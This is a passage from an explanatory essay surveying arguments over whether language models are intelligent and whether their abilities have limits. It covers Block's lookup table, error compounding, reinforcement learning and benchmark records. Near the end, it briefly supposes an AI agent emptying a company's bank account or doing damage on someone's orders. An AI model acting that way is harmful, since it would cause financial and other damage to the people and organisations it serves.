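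3. It misses what intelligence essentially is. Water is clear because of its chemical composition, and people can do mathematics because they are intelligent. Feser thinks that intelligence itself is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

Chen and his colleagues could avoid the circularity by listing the tasks, such as proving theorems and summarising contracts. They could answer the other two objections by pointing out that people traded gold for thousands of years before anyone knew that its atoms have 79 protons. Traders relied on agreed samples and on tests, much as the *Nature* comment relies on people as standard examples. Feser can reply that gold's inner structure turned out to matter, and that pyrite isn't gold even though it looks like it. But he doesn't include free will or great discoveries in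 his account of intelligence, so it doesn't support critics who argue that language models aren't intelligent because they lack those.

Feser also thinks we already know that the models only imitate intelligence. However well a stage magician performs, we know that he isn't doing real magic, because he uses sleight of hand and illusion. Feser says that a computer likewise responds only to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings. The first reader to comment on his article accused him of begging the question himself, because he offers no way to tell real intelligence from a very good simulation.

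A nerve cell also responds only to chemicals and voltages. If that kind of fact shows that a computer can't grasp meanings, it shows the same about a brain. Feser can avoid this conclusion because he believes that the human intellect is not wholly physical, but his argument then depends on a belief that many of his opponents reject.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a short reply in *Nature*, explains the difference between people and models without relying on that belief. He points out that nobody fully knows how human minds work, whereas engineers know that language models work through statistical training to predict tokens. He thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do without invoking intelligence. On his view, to establish that a machine had general intelligence, someone would have to show that its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour.

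Any machine would seem to fail this requirement once people understood how it worked. Strangely, if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, Vannacci's reasoning would no longer give us grounds for calling people intelligent either.

### A machine that looks up every answer

There is a better argument that it matters how a system produces its answers. In 1981 Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test:

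1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. An enormous team of programmers works through everything a judge could type at each point and writes one sensible reply to it. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The machine stores all the replies in a branching table.
4. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the matching branch and prints the stored reply. It then does the same with the judge's next remark.

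This machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, the credit would belong to the programmer who wrote the pun. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant games are no evidence of his own intelligence.

The table shows that good behaviour isn't enough for intelligence, even if it would continue in every possible conversation of a given length. The philosopher Tim Maudlin uses this example on Daily Nous to argue against the *Nature* comment. He adds that when we infer intelligence from someone's answers, we should use everything we know about how they got them. For example, a student's correct answer is better evidence of intelligence if she didn't have her phone with her.

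Nobody could build Block's machine, though. Suppose the judge has only 1,000 possible remarks to choose from at each turn. After 27 turns, the table would need

$$1{,}000^{27}=10^{81}$$

replies, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A language model with a trillion weights fits on an ordinary hard disk. It can't contain a stored reply for every conversation, so it must build its replies from something far more compact. Addition shows how much a general method can save. A table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have about 10<sup>20</sup> entries, while the method that children learn at school fits on a page and works for longer numbers too.

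Block doesn't require intelligent systems to work the way people do. He imagines Martians who behave like us but have very different minds, and says it would be chauvinistic to deny that they are intelligent. He objects to the table because its processing isn't rich enough. He isn't sure what that richness is, but suggests that it may involve applying general principles of learning and problem-solving. He says that if engineers build a machine with mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it exhibits will be its own. A model's small size is evidence that it uses general methods of some kind.

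Maudlin rightly replies that the size of the table doesn't matter, because the table only has to be conceivable to show that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. He also says language models prove that an unintelligent system that gives generally good answers can be much smaller than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

A program can be small without being intelligent. The early chatbot ELIZA, which Block also describes, took about 200 lines of code and responded to words like "father" with stock questions. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that ELIZA soon stops seeming like a real speaker, whereas language models don't. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, answer that the models' accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that even a consistent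 performance may only strengthen the illusion.

A critic could also compare the people who wrote the training text to Block's programmers. One commenter on Leiter Reports says that those people are intelligent and that the software that aggregates their work is not. That is fair when a model repeats a joke, but less convincing when GPT-3.5 identifies City 50337 as Paris, because no document it was trained on made that connection. Block himself thinks a performance is misleading to the degree that it merely echoes someone else's intelligence.

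### Explaining away successes and failures

Some critics look for evidence about the process in a model's mistakes. Suppose a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor may suspect that she memorised the answers. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this kind of reasoning the robustness strategy when critics apply it to language models. The critics argue that a model with a given ability would succeed on all tasks of that type, so its failures on some of them should make us less confident that it has the ability.

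Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning only when there is no better explanation of the failure. For example, language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. They compare this to a problem with perception rather than thought.

People also make predictable mistakes that don't show a general inability. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the Ark was Noah's. Early or small language models often gave the same answer.

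This defence needs a limit, because otherwise it could explain away every failure. A good excuse should lead to a prediction that can be tested. For instance, if tokens cause the trouble with "strawberry", a model should do better when someone types the word with spaces between the letters.

A similar dispute appears on Leiter Reports. One commenter says that when the statistician Gary Smith asked models for a picture of a possum with labelled body parts, they generally put the labels in the wrong places, such as "ear" pointing to a foot. The commenter attributes these errors to the models' lack of experience of the world outside text. A computer-vision engineer replies that developers had probably added vision to existing text models, and predicts that models will pass this test in one to three years. If they pass it without having bodies, their earlier failures will have been poor evidence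 that intelligence requires a body.

Other critics appeal to a model's history, for example by saying that its training to predict text explains its behaviour. Grzankowski and colleagues think that these arguments don't settle the matter either, and that both kinds of critic tend to assume what they need to prove. They conclude only that people may credit models with knowledge, beliefs and desires, as they do with animals, unless there is a good reason not to, and they urge much more caution about consciousness. This puts the burden of proof on the critics, but it doesn't show that the models are intelligent.

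Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, support the critics with some evidence from an experiment in which people and models judged how reliable news sources were. Their ratings often matched. But when the evidence was mixed, people often expressed doubt or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when told that the matter was uncertain. This is a serious fault in a system that people might rely on for advice. It is weaker evidence of a lack of intelligence, because many intelligent people are overconfident and because Block's Martians could be intelligent while using a different process from ours.

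### Dropping the word "intelligent"

Some of these disagreements may be only about words. The American philosopher William James described a man walking around a tree to try to see a squirrel clinging to the trunk, while the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. James's friends agreed about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, but argued about whether the man goes around the squirrel. He does if "going around" the squirrel means being north of it, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it and behind it.

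In 2011 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to detect such disputes:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a statement in other words that the two sides still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute is at least partly about something real. If there isn't, it was probably verbal.

Chen and colleagues claim that general intelligence has arrived, and Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus deny it. If we ban the word "intelligent" from this dispute, we must also ban "AGI". Without those words, both sides still agree that models do well on many tests of knowledge and reasoning, and that they don't have lasting goals of their own. So whether a system needs such goals to count as AGI is a verbal question between them.

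The two sides still disagree about how well the models cope with unfamiliar conditions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, citing medical studies, say that models that do well in tests do worse in real settings that differ only modestly from the tests. Researchers could settle this for a particular model by changing the conditions and measuring how far its performance falls. They also disagree about whether similar answers are good evidence of similar abilities. That is harder to settle, but experiments like the one with news sources can help.

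*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, argues that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of related abilities, so AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. A commenter on Leiter Reports compares the word to "game", which Ludwig Wittgenstein thought had no single definition. If aliens' favourite pastime were staring at a rock, we could argue for years about whether that was a game without learning anything more about them.

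Models can often be described more specifically than as "intelligent" or "not intelligent". *Six misconceptions about large language models* says that current models have substantial "functional understanding" in limited domains, where they can, for example, apply what they have learned to new cases, but that they lack bodies and don't keep learning as they go. Someone can accept all of this without deciding whether to call the models intelligent.

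Calling models intelligent, or not, can still have consequences. The engineer on Leiter Reports mentions that OpenAI has contract clauses that depend on AGI, and another commenter thinks people ask about intelligence partly to find out whether they owe the models anything. A contract can define its terms, but the moral question probably depends more on whether models can suffer than on whether they can do algebra.

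### Moving the goalposts

Defenders of AI complain that whenever a machine passes a test of intelligence, critics decide that it was never a test of intelligence. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) might look like an example. It accepts that language models have passed the Turing test by many measures and that ChatGPT can write a sonnet on demand, and then asks whether this makes ChatGPT intelligent.

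Critics can answer that some old tests did measure the wrong thing. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would also have general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it couldn't do anything except play chess. It would have been silly to call Deep Blue generally intelligent because of Hofstadter's guess.

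Tests can mislead in this way because we can infer more from a person's score than from the same score by a machine. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this *g*, for general intelligence. A person who passes the bar exam can almost certainly follow a recipe too, but we can't assume the same of a machine that passes it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using psychologists' research on *g*.

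The same fact weakens the *Nature* comment's demand for a single standard for people and models. We need little evidence to accept that a person is intelligent because we already know a lot about people. Researchers have to test more of a model's abilities separately, though separate testing matters less as models pass a wider range of tests.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, and that their opponents have redefined it as high benchmark scores or the ability to do most paid work. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, shows why the original idea was worth keeping. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also include "autonomous goal-directed behavior" in the original standards. If this means that models must choose their own goals, it requires more than the definition they cite from Legg and Hutter.

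A critic can reasonably replace a test by explaining what the old one missed and stating in advance what would count as passing the new one. Chollet did this in 2019, when he published the first ARC puzzles along with his objection to measuring skill alone. By the same standard, a critic may now ask a model to raise an important scientific question unprompted, but would also have to explain what solving other people's problems fails to show about intelligence.

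## Whether the missing abilities limit what language models can do

A critic can stop disputing whether language models are intelligent and still predict that they will never match people at intellectual work, because it requires an ability they lack. Critics have offered several arguments that the models' performance has a limit that no training can overcome. Most of these arguments start with a fact about how the models work and then have to show that it limits what the models can do.

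### Copying people and outplaying them

A language model can outperform the people it learns to imitate in pretraining. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of online games, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The first two reached ratings of about 1500 when they nearly always played the move to which they gave the highest probability.

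Averaging explains how this can happen. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the other 60% divide equally among six bad ones. A network that learned these proportions and chose moves at random in those proportions would find the best move 40% of the time. But the best move is four times as probable as any other, so a network that always plays the most probable move, in effect taking a vote among the players, will find it every time. The improvement in the real games came mostly from a small number of positions, which fits the way weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder.

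A vote can't remove an error that most voters share. If 55% of players fall into the same trap, the network will fall into it every time. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than its players, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that those players' moves were too similar for their errors to cancel out. They also say their result isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

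Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, applied the same idea to sentences about fictional people and places. They simulated 100 experts, who each got only 20% of the facts right, and trained GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. For any one fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 gave various wrong ones, so the right answer was usually the most common. The model got over 80% of the facts right.

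Abreu and colleagues describe two further ways a model can surpass every one of its sources. If people mostly write about what they know, a model can learn law from lawyers and cryptography from cryptographers. It can also combine facts that no single person has. If one expert knows which town a composer was born in and another knows which river runs through that town, the model can name the river at the composer's birthplace. Don Swanson combined facts in a similar way when he connected fish oil with Raynaud's disease.

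So a model can do better than its best single source. A critic can still argue that it can't exceed the combined knowledge of all its sources, and the chess experiment doesn't rule that out. But a model's training data doesn't have to come from people. AlphaZero learned Go from its own games, and in reinforcement learning a language model also learns from its own answers after a program has checked them.

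### Errors that add up

Yann LeCun's best-known argument for a ceiling concerns long answers. Let *e* be the probability that the next token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. Then the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

If the error rate is 1% per step, the chance that a 1,000-step answer is entirely right is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.004%. LeCun accepts that training can reduce the error rate but thinks that this can't eliminate the problem.

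Making *e* smaller helps more than one might expect, though. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task that a model completes half the time:

$$H=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-e)}$$

This gives 69 steps for an error rate of 1% and 693 for 0.1%. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would look tiny on a test of single steps, but it allows tasks ten times as long.

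Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and notes that it assumes the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. LeCun's own slide includes the words "assuming independence of errors", as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The assumption about repairs makes the largest difference. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability *e* = 0.01 at each step, but once it has gone wrong, it has a probability *r* = 0.2 at each step of noticing and getting back on track. The probability that it is on track after *n* steps is then

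$$P_n=\frac{r}{r+e}+\frac{e}{r+e}(1-r-e)^n$$

The second term soon becomes negligible, and the first is 0.2/0.21, or about 95%. The model therefore has about a 95% chance of being on track after 1,000 steps, compared with 0.004% if it can never recover. Miranda proposes testing which pattern fits systems that work with a proof checker, but reports no result yet.

*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) objects that the model itself can't undo an early error. The model can't remove a token it has generated, but it can write "that's wrong, because the sign should be negative" and continue from the corrected line. An agent can also delete faulty code and start again.

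How much this helps depends on how often the model detects its errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a comparison in which models had to correct their answers without outside help. The weakest model, which got 66% of its answers right at first, fixed 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest, with 94% right, fixed only 16.7%. If neither model changed any right answers to wrong ones, the weakest would still have about 25 wrong answers in every hundred and the strongest about five. The strongest model makes far fewer errors, but those that remain seem to be the kind that are hard for a model to detect on its own. A proof checker such as Lean doesn't have this problem, because it rejects an invalid step however plausible the step looks to the model.

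Errors can also make later errors more likely, in which case LeCun's formula is too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number, then named one word at a time and had the model keep a running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model, got nearly every first sum right, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. When the researchers put wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, models made more new mistakes unless they reasoned in writing before each answer. When models had to do many steps in a single turn, GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432.

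*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives LeCun some support. In its experiments, models received the exact procedure for puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell with length roughly as it would if small random errors accumulated. The paper interprets this as evidence that the models made such errors rather than failing to reason. In ordinary prose, though, many tokens are hard to get wrong. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, estimate that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. If 50 tokens out of 1,000 each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the rest have almost none, the whole text has about a 60% chance of being right. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their account as a synthesis of other people's results, and nobody has yet measured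 all its parts together.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how far repetition can go. Their Tower of Hanoi had 20 disks and needed 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to a language model chose each move, seeing only what it needed for that move. The program kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right move has probability *p* and there is one rival, the vote picks the right move with probability

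$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

With *p* = 0.99 and a lead of four votes, the vote picks a wrong move about once in 100 million moves, so the chance of completing the whole puzzle without a mistake is about 99%. The real system did complete it without a mistake. Without voting, the chance of this would be less than 10<sup>−4500</sup>.

A few lines of ordinary code can also solve this puzzle, and Meyerson and colleagues chose it only to test reliability. Their method requires someone to divide the task into steps, and the right answer at each step must be more probable than any wrong one. A mathematician looking for a proof doesn't know the steps in advance. LeCun's formula is therefore a good reason to add checks to a system, but it doesn't set a general limit on the length of the tasks the system can complete.

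### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything

The pretrained model may limit what a language model can do, even if the text people wrote does not. Some critics say that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already give. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt, but worse when given many.

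To see how this can happen, suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems, and training raises this to 90% for six of them but lowers it to zero for the other four. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 5% on average and the trained model 54%. With 100 attempts, the base model solves more than 99%, because 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> is about 0.994, while the trained model solves only 60%. Training has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve. The paper concludes that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new reasoning.

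If any success among many attempts counts, a model may get credit for a guess. Answers in the American mathematics competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. In 2025 Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an answer only if the reasoning was also right, and found that the trained models kept their lead even with many attempts.

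Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia challenged the conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles and other tasks as well as mathematics and code. It learned to solve some puzzles that the base model never solved, however many attempts it was given. On some mathematics tests, however, the trained model did little or no better than the base model when both had many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base. The results probably depend on the kind of problem and the length of the training, so they don't support a general rule in either direction.

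Even training that only sharpens a model can greatly change what people see it do. Suppose a proof needs three unusual steps, and the base model takes each with a probability of one in a thousand. The base model can in a strict sense already produce the proof, but it will do so about once in a billion attempts, too rarely for anyone to find out. If practice on easier problems raises each probability to 90%, the model will produce the proof 73% of the time.

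### A proof that human-like learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) make the much broader claim that they have proved no method of learning from data can produce human-like AI in a practical amount of time. They imagine an engineer who has perfect samples of the situations people meet and the ways they respond. The engineer must use these samples to find a program of limited size that behaves as people do at least slightly more often than chance. The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also give a fast method for a large family of hard problems, which nearly all computer scientists believe does not exist.

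Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no fast method could learn every possible pattern of situations and responses, including patterns built to be as difficult as possible, but an engineer only needs a method that learns the human pattern. Similarly, nobody knows a fast method for solving every Sudoku grid of any size, but people regularly solve the ones in newspapers.

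To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" mathematically, show that human behaviour is one of the hard patterns, and consider which patterns a particular kind of network learns easily. David Wolpert's result about machine learning has the same limitation, because some rules are far more common than others in the real world. If Guerzhoy's objection is right, as it seems to be, van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved a limit on what language models can do, though human behaviour could still be hard to learn.

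### Work that no program can check

Richard Meadows makes a less mathematical argument on Deep Dish, that AI is below human level where the rules are vague and no program can reward correct answers. Pretraining easily teaches a model that people drink water and not mercury, but nobody can score a page for being as good as Hemingway. Human raters with good taste can help, but he thinks their ratings produce a blurred average of good writers instead of a writer with a distinct style.

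Several readers replied that AI companies began with mathematics and code because those were easiest, and that they will extend the training to other work. Some added that a neural network can approximate any function, presumably including whatever the brain computes. In the follow-up on Deep Dish, Meadows quotes Ben Chugg's answer that this theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists. The network might be impossibly large, and training might not find it. Chugg is right about the theorem, but his answer gives no reason to think that training will fail.

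Some evidence suggests that models can improve at tasks without a checkable answer. Chakrabarty and his colleagues trained GPT-4o on the complete works of individual authors, with no program grading its prose, and trained readers came to prefer that prose to the work of human writers. But this training needed a body of excellent examples, which does not exist for a new style.

For research, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, reports on TasteVal, a benchmark of the judgment that scientists call taste. Models design experiments on eight problems in AI development, interpret the results and decide what to try next, and the benchmark compares them with 24 experts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times the human baseline on a scale that measures savings in computing power, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It did so at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. By the benchmark's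 measure, the models' taste had doubled every three months since December 2025. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Opus 5.5.)

TasteVal weakens Meadows's argument, because choosing the next experiment is a vague task that used to depend on experience, but it doesn't refute the argument. TasteVal defines taste as including the choice of interesting problems, yet it gives the models the problems. Its experiments also end in a measurement, such as how well a newly trained network performs. A model therefore soon finds out whether its idea worked, while a historian choosing between two explanations of a war gets no such measurement.

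### Earlier limits and the record

Anyone who now proposes a limit has to consider how quickly models have passed earlier ones. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be before a model fails at it half the time. It counts length by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (both 2026), it gives these figures:

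| Model | Date | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Between 2019 and 2025 the length doubled about every seven months. Estimates of the doubling time since 2024 range from about three months to just over four. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the recent values by up to a fifth, a small change compared with the rise from minutes to hours.

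METR says that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Most of the tasks involve software, and models do worse on the untidier ones, which are more like real work. Meadows emphasises this gap but accepts that models are improving on the untidier tasks.

Success half the time is also a low standard. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent's chance of failing might be roughly the same in each minute of a task. If so, a model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. The shorter length matters more for work that must be reliable, such as paying a company's invoices.

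Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI, rose even faster. When the set appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version in September 2026. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems, which is a reason for some caution about its models' scores.

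A program can check every FrontierMath answer, so scores on the benchmark provide little evidence about Meadows's argument. The scores do count against the prediction that hard mathematics would stay out of reach because models only predict the next token. So do the proofs that models have since produced and their scores on the ARC puzzles.

A record of failed predictions doesn't prove that the next one will fail. In a lecture reported by R&D World, Gary Marcus compared the rule that larger models are better to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Both are observed trends, not laws of nature, and he says that Moore's law ran out. David Deutsch would go further and say that someone who expects METR's curve to continue only because it has continued so far is reasoning like Russell's chicken.

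Supporters of the trend partly explain it by saying that more computing power and better training make each step more reliable, and that small gains in reliability make much longer tasks possible. But this explanation doesn't establish how long companies can keep paying for more computing power, or whether every kind of step will keep improving.

### Evidence on the sceptics' side

In his October 2025 lecture, Marcus cited two disappointing models, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. He had predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming, and many users found it so. The models of the following year make it seem less likely that progress was stalling with GPT-5. His older objection has held up better. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks often have trouble with problems that differ from those in their training. His examples include image generators that can't label the parts of an elephant.

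A newer benchmark, Humanity's Sixth Sense, supports him. It has 522 questions about photographs and video clips, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. Clark reports that people got 93.1% right and GPT-6 Astra, the best-scoring model, got only 53.6%. The same model solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, so doing well at very hard problems doesn't guarantee doing well at easy ones of another kind.

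The two most common mistakes were missing a decisive detail and misidentifying an object or person, which together caused about 40% of the failures. Those look like problems of perception more than of reasoning, and better vision might fix them. LeCun gave a deeper reason in a debate that The Decoder describes, arguing that language models lack a basic understanding of physical reality, however much they know from text. His opponent, the physicist Adam Brown, saw no sign that progress was levelling off and compared training to evolution, in which a simple rule produced very complicated results. Clark also reads the bookcase results in the models' favour. Models built mainly for text already answer half of the questions, though many people had said that such questions would require a different kind of system. Later scores on this benchmark will help test LeCun's view, which implies that more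 of the same training won't close the gap.

Marcus doesn't think AI is at its limit. He wants systems with specialised parts, and his favourite is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the positions of atoms in biological molecules. An agent that uses Lean to check its proofs is partly a system of this kind, so he could count its successes as support for his view. But he would then be describing a limit on bare language models, not on what people can build with them.

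The best evidence for the sceptics may come from the AI companies, which use the models more heavily than almost anyone. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, although Anthropic's own models made these ratings. Even so, the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) reads OpenAI's data on real research tasks as flat. If models were close to replacing researchers, we would expect to see it first at these companies.

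Both of Anthropic's findings can be true. Suppose AI makes half of a research project ten times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it goes only 1.8 times as fast. Researchers may still have to wait for a training run to finish, or for a colleague to decide which result matters. Since the pace has not doubled, something is holding research back, but it could be a shortage of computing power as easily as a missing ability in the model. Naam's reading is harder to explain this way, because it concerns how well the models do the tasks, not how quickly a whole company moves. It fits the view that models improve much faster on problems with clean answers than on everyday research.

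### Results and the abilities behind them

Many people interested in these limits don't mind what we call the models. If an agent empties a company's bank account, the company loses the same amount whether or not the agent has free will. If a model finds a drug that cures a disease, patients benefit even if philosophers decide the model wasn't creative. Language models can therefore be defended on the grounds that their usefulness and danger depend on what they achieve.

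Critics can reasonably answer that a missing ability matters because it would eventually show in the results. If models can't create new explanations, as Deutsch believes, they will fail whenever a problem needs one. A system with no initiative won't notice a danger that nobody told it to look for. On this view, critics can use the argument about abilities to predict which failures will remain after the easy ones are fixed.

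That makes the argument useful but also open to refutation. Suppose a critic says that proving a certain theorem requires creativity, and a model then proves it. Either the model was creative or the theorem could be proved without creativity. In both cases, the supposed lack of creativity didn't stop the model from proving the theorem. Critics can keep their argument informative by naming the results they expect never to see, as Deutsch did when he accepted a test involving quantum gravity.

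The strongest prediction now seems to be that models will keep solving problems people give them but won't raise one that opens a new field. If that is still true after ten more years of progress in other areas, it will be good evidence that models lack some ability. But most work consists of solving problems that somebody else has set, so a model with only that limitation could still replace many workers, or do enormous damage on someone's orders.
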